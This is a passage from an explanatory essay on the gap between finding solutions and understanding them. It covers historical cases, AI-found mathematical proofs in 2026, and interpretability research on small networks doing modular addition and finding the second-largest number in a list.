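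In modern terms, an engine can turn at most 1 − T_c/T_h of its heat into work, where T_c and T_h are the temperatures of its cold and hot sides, measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C (373 K) and cooling water at 20 °C (293 K), the limit is about 21%. Newcomen's engines achieved roughly 1%. James Watt thought of the separate condenser in 1765, 59 years before Carnot's theory, and used it to make much more efficient engines.

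How long the explanation took therefore depends on what counts as an explanation. If describing the steps by which the engine works is enough, Newcomen's engine had an explanation from the beginning. Deducing the best that any engine could perform took more than a century. Carnot also had a hundred years of working engines to think about, and he probably would not have arrived at his theory without them.

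Explaining how aspirin works took almost as long. Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, made a pure form of the drug in 1897. John Vane explained how it relieves pain, fever and inflammation 74 years later, in 1971. He used ground-up guinea-pig lungs, which can turn a fatty acid into prostaglandins, substances that contribute to all three symptoms. Adding aspirin reduced the amount of prostaglandin the tissue made, and larger doses reduced it more. In 1975, Gerald Roth and Philip Majerus traced the effect to a chemical group that aspirin attaches to the enzyme that makes prostaglandins.

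In 1897, nobody could have explained aspirin's effects as Vane later did, because Ulf von Euler didn't name prostaglandins until 1935. Chemists knew the drug's exact structure, but they didn't know about the substances whose production it blocks. Olah suggests that very capable networks may use concepts alien to people, which would be a similar obstacle, although people can at least examine everything a network computes.

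The four-colour theorem is an example from pure mathematics. In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that they are. They showed that every map contains at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer spent more than a thousand hours checking that none of these arrangements can appear in the smallest map that needs a fifth colour, so no such map exists.

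Four mathematicians reduced the list to 633 arrangements in a proof they published in 1997, but they still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version in which software checked every logical step. Nobody doubts the theorem, but 50 years after Appel and Haken, nobody has found a proof short enough to check by hand. Percy Heawood's 1890 proof that five colours are enough fits on about a page. The lack of a short proof for four colours is what we would expect if some solutions have no compact description, as Lillicrap and Kording suspect of some networks, but someone could still find a short proof.

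The length of these gaps in years doesn't measure how much work the explanations took. Few chemists were trying to explain aspirin in 1910, and more effort might not have helped until biologists had discovered prostaglandins. The delay before Karatsuba's discovery is similarly poor evidence of how much work it took to find his method. The three cases do show that people can use, and even improve, a solution for generations without an explanation.

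### Proofs that AI systems found in 2026

AI systems have produced mathematical solutions much faster than people can understand them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

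Three hours may understate the time it took to find each family of results. If the unsuccessful attempts took as long as the successful ones, the total is about 32 hours per family. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated one manuscript's argument and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October, leaving 719, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised another 14. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.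 Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he thinks some proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Understanding the solutions has taken longer than checking them. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at did better at citing other people's work. In an article reprinted in Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He told her he couldn't make sense of the paper and, as a journal editor, would have thrown it straight in the bin.

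72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, says that an OpenAI proof removed several technical complications from the work of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London. The proof covers a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry. Kim is glad to have the result, but he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof yet. If it is correct, he can benefit from it anyway, just as doctors in 1950 could prescribe aspirin without knowing how it worked.

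A computer check can also leave people unsure which argument they are supposed to understand. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports the company's claim that its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the computer-checked Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Someone who studied the paper could therefore understand an argument that the computer never checked.

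### The Riemann hypothesis

The gap between checking and understanding is largest for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that no person could read that much code, but Lean checks the logic with a small program called the kernel. It adds that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

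Checking the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof and lists the tests its supporters ran. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which specialists had already vetted, and several separate programs accepted the proof.

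Alpöge could not do for the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis what Karatsuba did for his own method. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him acknowledging that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how he steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the subject. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who was delighted by the result, noted that no human yet fully understood it.

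The proof then shrank quickly. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/220 of the original length. They also released one of about 300,000 lines, written to be more readable. The readable version is about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest proof of a result isn't necessarily the easiest to follow. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) also notes that a shorter computer proof still differs from an argument written for mathematicians to study. It is unsurprising that the longer proof came first, since, as Levin points out, a shorter proof can be much harder to find than a longer one.

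Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the compact version passed all of his checks on 26 November, including a five-hour run in which six kernels accepted it. He has also been writing a guide for human readers, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The second draft, which is 265 pages long, derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. The Lean proof covers the whole argument, but nobody has yet turned all of it into mathematics a specialist can read.

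The outline is already clearer. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, Rubinstein explains the basic argument in 15 steps. One of its central ideas is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. In a simple case, a whole number that is divisible by a million but smaller than a million in size must be zero. Two other projects have produced expositions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, largely with AI, and no independent person had reviewed either in full by the beginning of December. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation dated 2 December but does not derive one arithmetic bound.

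Twelve days is far too short a time to judge how hard the proof is to explain, and the answer will depend on whose search for a proof is used as the comparison. Mathematicians tried to prove the hypothesis for 167 years without success. If specialists can explain this proof after a few years of work, people will have found it much easier to understand a proof than to invent one. Explaining it may still take them longer than it took Alpöge and Claude to find it. An automated search for a readable explanation might be faster than either, judging by how quickly Sernau's team and Claude shortened the code.

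Mathematicians have sometimes come to understand a result that an AI system found first. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that in May 2026 the company's model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and that the disproof had already inspired further work by August. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its results as fruitful, but building on a disproof usually requires some understanding of how it works.

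Readers also get more help from all these proofs than from a trained network. Alpöge's code builds on Mathlib, a shared library of formalised mathematics, so a specialist can look up what each definition means and which earlier results a step relies on. According to 72news.ru, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people had built. A network's weights come with no definitions, and researchers have to work out whether the network uses any concept they already know.

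## Whether people can recognise what a network has learned: the case of modular addition

Modular addition is the task on which researchers have tried hardest to recognise what a network has learned. It means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock the modulus is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the task as a standard testbed for interpretability on small networks. Since 2023, at least half a dozen teams have analysed networks trained on modular addition or closely related tasks, and most of them found something that an earlier team had missed.

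### A network that adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add modulo 113. Its input is two numbers from 0 to 112 followed by an equals sign. It scores each of the 113 possible answers, and the highest-scoring one is its output. The network first replaces each input number with its own list of 128 values, called an embedding. Training sets these values too, so at the start nothing in the network indicates that 5 comes after 4. A single layer follows, with 512 neurons and four attention heads that combine information from different positions in the input. The network has about 227,000 parameters.

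Only 113 × 113, or 12,769, sums are possible. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them for 40,000 passes. By about the 1,400th pass, the network had memorised the training sums but still did badly on the others. Around the 10,000th pass, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Memorised answers don't help with new sums, so by then the network must have learned a general method.

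### Addition by rotation

The method spaces the numbers evenly around a circle and adds their angles. With modulus 7, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 3 is at 154.3° and 6 is at 308.6°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. This is the right answer because 3 + 6 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

The network works with the sines and cosines of these angles. Let p be the modulus and let w = 2πk/p, where the whole number k, the frequency, sets how many steps round the circle separate one number from the next. For inputs a and b, the embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention heads and neurons then combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

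cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

In the example with k = 1, these come to −0.22 and 0.97, the coordinates of 2 on the circle. In the last step, the output weights score every candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is 1 when c is correct and lower for every other candidate. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the scores are:

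| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer, 2, scores only 0.38 higher than the next-best candidates, 1 and 3. With k = 2, consecutive numbers are two steps apart on the circle, so the neighbours of 2 are now 5 and 6. Wrong candidates that score well at one frequency score badly at the other, so adding the scores widens the gap to 1.60.

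With modulus 113 the points are much closer together, and at any single frequency the best wrong answer scores 0.998. At k = 14, for instance, an answer off by 8 gets this score, but at k = 35 it scores −0.99. An answer off by 16 scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, but its score is negative at a third, k = 52. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### The evidence for the rotation method

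The first clue was that values inside the network rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. Nanda and his colleagues applied a Fourier transform, a standard tool for splitting a signal into waves. The embedding made significant use of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, five of which mattered in later parts of the network.

They then looked for each step of the calculation. The weights from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. When they measured how strongly the neurons' activity matched each pattern, they got values very close to cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), as the method requires. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each closely followed a single frequency. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in all 1.4 million scores the network can produce.

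The researchers used ablations to test whether the network depended on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the error, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%, so the parts that the explanation leaves out had been slightly worsening the network's performance. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, gave similar results, but each used its own set of three or four frequencies.

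Knowing the method also let Nanda and colleagues trace how it formed. They tested copies of the network saved during training, letting each use only the five final frequencies. The rotation method had been growing since about the 1,400th pass, long before accuracy on new sums jumped. The training procedure penalised large weights, and rotation needs smaller weights than memorising does, so training gradually removed the memorised answers. Without this penalty or something like it, the network never learned the general method. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated such measurements most completely in grokking, but usually derive them from the finished mechanism. Tracking how training found the solution therefore required the work of explaining that solution first.

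### The clock and the pizza

Nanda's team described the algorithm as fully reverse engineered. Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can solve the same task differently. They called the rotation method the Clock. They trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary transformer. In the other, they fixed the attention to always give both inputs equal weight, so it could no longer help multiply sines and cosines together.

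Both networks arranged the numbers in circles and answered perfectly, but the one with fixed attention didn't behave as the Clock would. Its score for the correct answer depended on how far apart the two inputs were, which the Clock formula doesn't allow. Small changes to the first input's embedding also affected a score in almost exactly the same way as small changes to the second's, whereas in the Clock they generally have different effects. Someone who looked only at the embeddings would probably have concluded that both networks used the Clock.

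The second network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. For any given answer, the midpoints of all the pairs that produce it lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. Zhong and his colleagues called this the Pizza, because the region closest to each line is a pair of opposite slices. Its score for a candidate is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

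The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. Modulo 7, both 1 + 1 and 3 + 6 give 2. At k = 1, the midpoint of 1 and 1 is on the circle itself, so the correct answer gets a score of 1. The points for 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre and the correct answer scores only 0.22. At k = 2, the same two points are neighbours, and the score is 0.90. This is another reason the Pizza needs several circles, since a circle that hardly separates the possible answers for one pair can be supplemented by another that does. With only one circle left, the network's accuracy was 33%, and with three it was 91%. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

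The earlier account left out how much the learned solution depends on details of the architecture. As Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from fixed to normal, networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Some networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions. Zhong's team left these for later study, so many networks that added perfectly remained unexplained.

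### Two explanations of the same networks

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, asked whether the rotation method was an example of something more general. In mathematics, a group is a collection of things with a rule for combining any two of them, where every combination can be undone. The remainders modulo 113 form a group under addition. So do the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, combined by doing one after the other. Representation theory studies ways to assign a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For remainders, the matrices are rotations.

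Chughtai's team proposed that a network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer. It compares them using the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which is largest for the correct answer. For modular addition the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the score in the table above. So the trigonometric method is one case of a method that works for every finite group, though it had looked like a special trick.

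They tested this on networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. Traces for two sets of matrices accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores, and the error fell by 70% when they kept only that part. Networks trained on six other groups fitted the pattern too. But networks with the same data and architecture used different matrices depending on their random starting weights, so researchers can't infer from an explanation of one network exactly what they will find in the next.

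*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same task with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion, that neurons respond to cosets. One coset is the set of all rearrangements that move the first object to fifth place. There are 25 cosets of this kind, one for each combination of object and place, and knowing which of them contain a rearrangement is enough to identify it among the 120.

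The simplest neurons detect whether a rearrangement is even or odd, meaning whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. Suppose a neuron receives +1 if the first input is even and −1 if it is odd, and the reverse for the second input. If both inputs are even or both odd, the total is 0, and the combined rearrangement is even. If the first is even and the second odd, the total is 2 and the neuron fires. If the first is odd and the second even, the total is −2, which the neuron's cut-off turns into 0. Detecting that case requires a second neuron with the signs reversed.

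A computer search matched each neuron with the subgroup whose cosets best explained its values. This was feasible because the group of rearrangements of five objects has only 156 subgroups. In 228 networks trained on rearrangements of five or six objects, over 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and most were nearly constant on each coset.

In one intervention on the networks, Stander and colleagues replaced the cut-off with the absolute value, which would let a single neuron catch both odd cases. The average error fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement they say the matrix account doesn't predict. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from the even-or-odd calculation. They also proved that the number of cosets two rearrangements share correlates with the traces, so Chughtai's formula could fit the scores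 even if the networks didn't multiply matrices.

Chughtai's account fitted the scores well and passed its ablations, yet another team could explain most of the same evidence with a different mechanism, so the evidence in such studies needs to be treated with great caution. Stander and his coauthors said they had completely reverse engineered their own networks, but still wrote that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about one's conclusions, even in such a simple setting.

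### Later revisions

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both Chughtai's and Stander's teams had overlooked. From networks trained to rearrange four objects, they extracted four vectors that form the corners of a tetrahedron. The matrix for each rearrangement moves every corner onto another corner. The signal a neuron receives from one input depends only on where that input's matrix sends a particular corner, so it is the same for all rearrangements that send the corner to the same place. Those rearrangements form a coset. This structure explains both the matrices that Chughtai's team had noticed and the cosets that Stander's team had found.

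Wu and colleagues also tested the new account more strictly, by turning it into a proof about accuracy. They could then guarantee that 45% of their networks for five objects were right at least 95% of the time, while the two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. For the other networks, the explanation or the proof may still be incomplete.

The explanation of modular addition also had a gap. In the Pizza, the midpoint lies at half the angle the network needs, and it wasn't clear how the neurons double it. Zhong's team had pointed out that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, which gives one way to double the angle. At t = 22.5°, for example, the first is 0.54 and the second is 0.71. But the trained networks used a more complicated combination of neurons. Yip and colleagues (2024), whose work Wu and colleagues summarise, found that the neurons can be understood as doing numerical integration,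 which approximates the area under a curve by adding up many thin strips.

The mathematics behind this is short. Suppose that for every direction φ around the circle, a neuron outputs cos(t − φ) when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each output by cos 2φ and adding the results gives a total exactly proportional to cos 2t. A network with a finite number of neurons can approximate this sum. Earlier researchers knew what the neurons produced together, but not why that particular set of cut-off cosines produced it.

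McCracken and colleagues then argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one strategy. The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 5 is the only number below 12 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. Prime moduli such as 7 and 113 can't be split into smaller factors as 12 can, so the networks use an approximate version, in which each frequency gives a set of candidate answers and the correct answer is the one in every set. In the table above, the candidates with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3 at k = 1, and 2, 5 and 6 at k = 2, so the answer is 2, the only candidate in both sets.

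McCracken's team calls such sets approximate cosets, which connects modular addition with what Stander had found for rearrangements. The number of frequencies the strategy needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which fits the handful that Nanda's networks used. Zhong had emphasised how different the Clock and the Pizza are. In the team's view, that account missed that both carry out the same strategy, much as two compilers can turn the same program into different machine code. The team reports that its description fits every architecture it tested.

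*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines how a two-layer network turns its waves into exactly the right answer, and claims to settle the question with experiments and theory. It may do so, but earlier teams also described their accounts as complete.

Large language models may not add the way small networks do. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues about Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. When asked which month comes six months after August, or which day comes five days after Wednesday, the model reuses the base-10 machinery it uses for ordinary addition rather than a separate mechanism for each cycle. A researcher who knew only the small networks might have looked for a circle with twelve positions.

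### What the explanation cost

A programmer would write this modular addition in Python as `(a + b) % 113`. Training the network took 40,000 passes through about 3,800 sums. That is roughly 6 × 10¹⁴ operations, using the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each item of input, and would take some minutes on one modern graphics chip.

Explaining the solution took far longer than training the network or writing a program that does modular addition. Nanda's team wrote that their analysis required "significant amounts of manual effort", and other researchers were still adding to the explanation three years later. Three years is an overestimate for the original network, since later teams studied other architectures and other mathematical groups. But even the first paper was a substantial research project, so on this task interpreting the network was clearly harder for people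 than writing the program.

The comparison with a programmer is flawed because the line of Python doesn't use the network's method. A person asked to build modular addition using only weighted sums and cut-offs would have a much harder job, and might well not think of the Pizza algorithm. Nobody has measured how long that would take.

Once someone has described a method, finding it in other networks takes little effort. Chughtai automated his analysis to cover many more models, Zhong's two measurements sort networks into Clocks and Pizzas automatically, and Stander's program checks every neuron against every subgroup. These searches can only find structure that somebody has already described, so we can infer little from them about how much effort an automated search for an unfamiliar method would take.

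Johannes Mayer and Steven Byrnes, who both write about AI safety, disagreed in an online exchange about whether modular addition is a typical case. Mayer objected to a post by John Wentworth that seemed to him to imply that neural networks are no less interpretable than other kinds of system. He pointed out that even written in clean Python, the network's Fourier method would be harder for people to understand than the obvious program. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the learned solution itself and would remain after someone had extracted it from the weights.

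Byrnes replied that this is "not a central example" of what to expect. The Python version of modular addition has no unlabelled parameters, and he doubted that any system could do a real-world task without them. He thought it fairer to compare an image classifier that has 100 million weights with one that has 5 million lines of Python and a million meaningless variable names. He expected the code to be only a little easier to understand.

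Mayer answered that code is easier to prove things about, and that a program could rewrite code step by step into a more readable form without changing what it does. He guessed that some weaker but more readable image classifiers need only a few hundred lines, though he said he hadn't looked into them much. Byrnes thought no program that short could recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object because, like Lillicrap and Kording, he thinks the visual world is too detailed for a short program to capture.

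Mayer's example does show that training can produce a stranger method than a person would choose, but Byrnes is right that the size of the gap doesn't carry over to other tasks. The gap is so wide for modular addition because people already had a one-line solution, which they lack for Flint's example of telling cats from dogs.

### Why people recognised the method

Spencer Becker-Kahn, a mathematician, argued that the network's method is more natural than many people had realised. One reason is that the remainders modulo 113 form a group, and representation theory's standard way to represent that group is with rotations. Becker-Kahn stressed that such judgements are subjective, and he didn't claim to have explained the whole algorithm. A critic compared him to the mathematicians in a joke who call a result obvious once somebody has shown it to them, and suggested that predicting something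 new would be more impressive. Becker-Kahn answered that he had never called the method obvious, and that insights that are easy to state can be among the hardest to find. He added that mathematicians usually have to start from results somebody else has observed before their ideas can predict anything. The critic eventually agreed that the argument was useful.

Becker-Kahn's claim is hard to test because of hindsight, the same problem Fischhoff's students had, but some evidence doesn't depend on hindsight. Becker-Kahn relayed a remark by Nanda that another researcher had roughly predicted the algorithm, although this is a second-hand report of an informal prediction. The general version for groups also came from someone who recognised the mathematics. Chughtai and colleagues thank Joe Benton and Sam Marks for a conversation at a party, where Benton and Marks noticed the connection with representation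 theory, and they credit Marks with the core idea of the algorithm. They knew of no earlier publication of it, so the exact procedure was new, but mathematicians had worked out all its components long before.

Stander's team had the same kind of help. They could run their networks on every possible input and search lists of subgroups that mathematicians had already compiled. Even so, the team found the project challenging and the circuits surprising.

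Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, tried to extract general concepts from networks trained to combine the elements of a group. They found hints that networks trained on modular arithmetic capture the fact that the order of the inputs doesn't matter. Simple classifiers could also use a network's internal values to pick out the members of certain subgroups, although the training data didn't label them. The researchers knew exactly what they were looking for each time, but they couldn't extract the identity element, the one that changes nothing (0 in addition), which is one of the most basic ideas in the subject.

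People recognised how these networks add because the mathematics already existed. Anyone who plotted the networks' values could have seen that they were periodic, but seeing that the waves added numbers required trigonometry, and seeing why the same approach works for rearrangements required group theory. The researchers didn't have to invent either subject, so their work shows how hard it is to recognise a method built from known mathematics, but not how hard it would be to understand one that needed new mathematics.

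## How far the smallest trained networks have been explained

Researchers needed trigonometry and group theory to recognise how networks do modular addition. Finding the second-largest number in a list only requires comparing numbers, and a network can learn to do it with far fewer parameters. Yet researchers have fully explained only the smallest networks that learned this task.

These networks belong to AlgZoo, a collection that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform four kinds of simple task. *AlgZoo* argues that people who want complete explanations have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous networks and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. ARC thinks that explaining a network with a few hundred parameters probably has to become fairly easy before anyone can completely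 explain a language model with billions.

### A network that reads one number at a time

ARC studied three networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Given 1, 3 and 2, the right answer is the third position, where the 2 is. Each network is recurrent, meaning it processes the numbers one at a time and stores information about them in a set of hidden neurons. At each step, every hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the new number and the previous values of all the hidden neurons, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. After the last number, a final set of weights turns the hidden values into a score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score.

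With d hidden neurons and n numbers to read, such a network has d weights for the incoming number, d² between the hidden neurons and nd for the scores. The researchers measured accuracy on numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They also built a network of their own for each list length:

| Numbers in the list | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy of trained network | Accuracy of hand-built network | Is the trained network explained? |
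|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 hidden neurons | No |

### Ten parameters

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The hand-built network for this task has ten weights, each +1 or −1. After it reads x and then y, its first neuron holds y − x and its second holds x − y, with any negative value replaced by 0. For 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0. The final weights give the first position a score of 2 and the second a score of −2, so the network correctly chooses the first.

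The trained network's weights have the same pattern of signs but uneven sizes, and the researchers had to work out what mistakes this causes. They treated x and y as the coordinates of a point on a plane. Each neuron is on or off at each step, and the possible combinations divide the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the second position's score minus the first's equals ax − by, where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the wedge. The network is right if this difference is positive when x is larger and negative when y is larger.

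In four of the wedges, comparing a with b is enough to prove that the network never makes a mistake. The other two contain the line x = y, where the right answer changes. In those wedges a and b differ by about one part in 2^11, or 2,048, so the network switches its answer along a line at a very slight angle to x = y. The angle between the two lines is about 1/4,096 of a radian. Wrong answers occur only in the two slivers between the lines, one on each side of the origin, which together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full turn is 2π radians, and a pair of independent normal numbers is equally likely to point in any direction, so the error rate is

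1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 12,900

ARC rounds this to 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate the researchers measured by running the network.

### When an explanation is complete

For ARC, explaining why a network performs well means deducing an estimate of its accuracy from its parameters, called a mechanistic estimate. Such estimates can be very crude. For example, someone who knows only that a network chooses between ten positions can estimate that it will be right 10% of the time. ARC therefore measures an estimate's quality in two ways.

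ARC's surprise accounting measures surprise in bits. Correctly calling a fair coin toss is one bit of surprise, and calling ten in a row is ten bits. An explanation can contain surprises of its own, when a check on the weights comes out in a way that nobody had reason to expect. ARC adds these to any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains after the explanation.

For the smallest network, the explanation starts by checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in absolute value. These are 14 yes-or-no questions, so they take 14 bits. Comparing a with b in the four outer wedges adds 4 bits. Finding that a and b agree to one part in 2^11 adds 11 bits in each of the two remaining wedges, for a total of 40 bits. This leaves almost no surprise, because the calculation predicts the error rate nearly exactly.

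The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers a network fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. If each check were an independent coin toss, random weights would pass all of them about once in 2^40 tries, or roughly a trillion. ARC thinks training plausibly did about this much selection, since it probably had to make a and b almost equal to reach such high accuracy. The researchers are "relatively comfortable" claiming a full understanding, though they have no independent count of the optimisation to compare with their 40 bits.

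This rule prevents a long list of checks from counting as an explanation. Checking the wedges one by one works for the smallest network, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the largest of the three networks, 16 neurons over ten steps can be on or off in 2^160 combinations. Only some of these can occur, but checking every region would still take far more bits than the weights contain. At 32 bits each, the 432 weights hold 13,824 bits, and training can't have done more than 13,824 bits of selection.

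ARC's other measure compares the estimate with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. For the smallest network, a few operations give the accuracy to within one part in 13,000, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. A single estimate could be close by luck, so the researchers add noise to the weights to produce many variants with different accuracies, then average the squared error of the estimates across the variants.

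Sampling is hard to beat because small networks take so little compute to run. One run of the 432-parameter network takes 2,880 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, which a laptop can do in under a second. Those runs estimate the network's accuracy with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate has to do at least as well with the same number of multiplications. This comparison doesn't include the time researchers spend working out how to make the estimate, so it measures how useful an explanation is rather than how much work it took to find.

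### Where the analysis stopped

The 32-parameter network already has so many regions that ARC does not accept checking each one as an explanation. The researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. Their estimates roughly match those from sampling, and they think they more or less fully understand the network, although they are less sure of this than they are for the smaller one.

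For the 432-parameter network, the researchers looked for features in the hidden neurons instead. Neurons 2 and 4 are nearly independent of the rest. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one (or zero, if none was positive), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that value. Their sum is the largest number so far.

Three more neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest number. Neuron 6 holds the same difference but leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest instead. After the network has read 1, 3 and 2, neuron 7 holds 3 − 2 = 1. Neuron 6 leaves out the 3, so it holds 2 − 2 = 0. Neuron 1 leaves out the 1, so it also holds 3 − 2 = 1. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, so neuron 6's lower value shows that the 3 was the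 largest.

These descriptions are approximate, and they cover only 5 of the 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, so the researchers couldn't isolate them in the same way. The small errors in the approximations also matter more as the neurons become more complicated. Knowing what the five neurons do isn't enough to deduce why the network is wrong about one time in 21. ARC expects that a full explanation would have to combine features like these with the symmetry method from the 32-parameter network, mostly using an algorithm, and calls this a formidable challenge.

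### A better network built by hand

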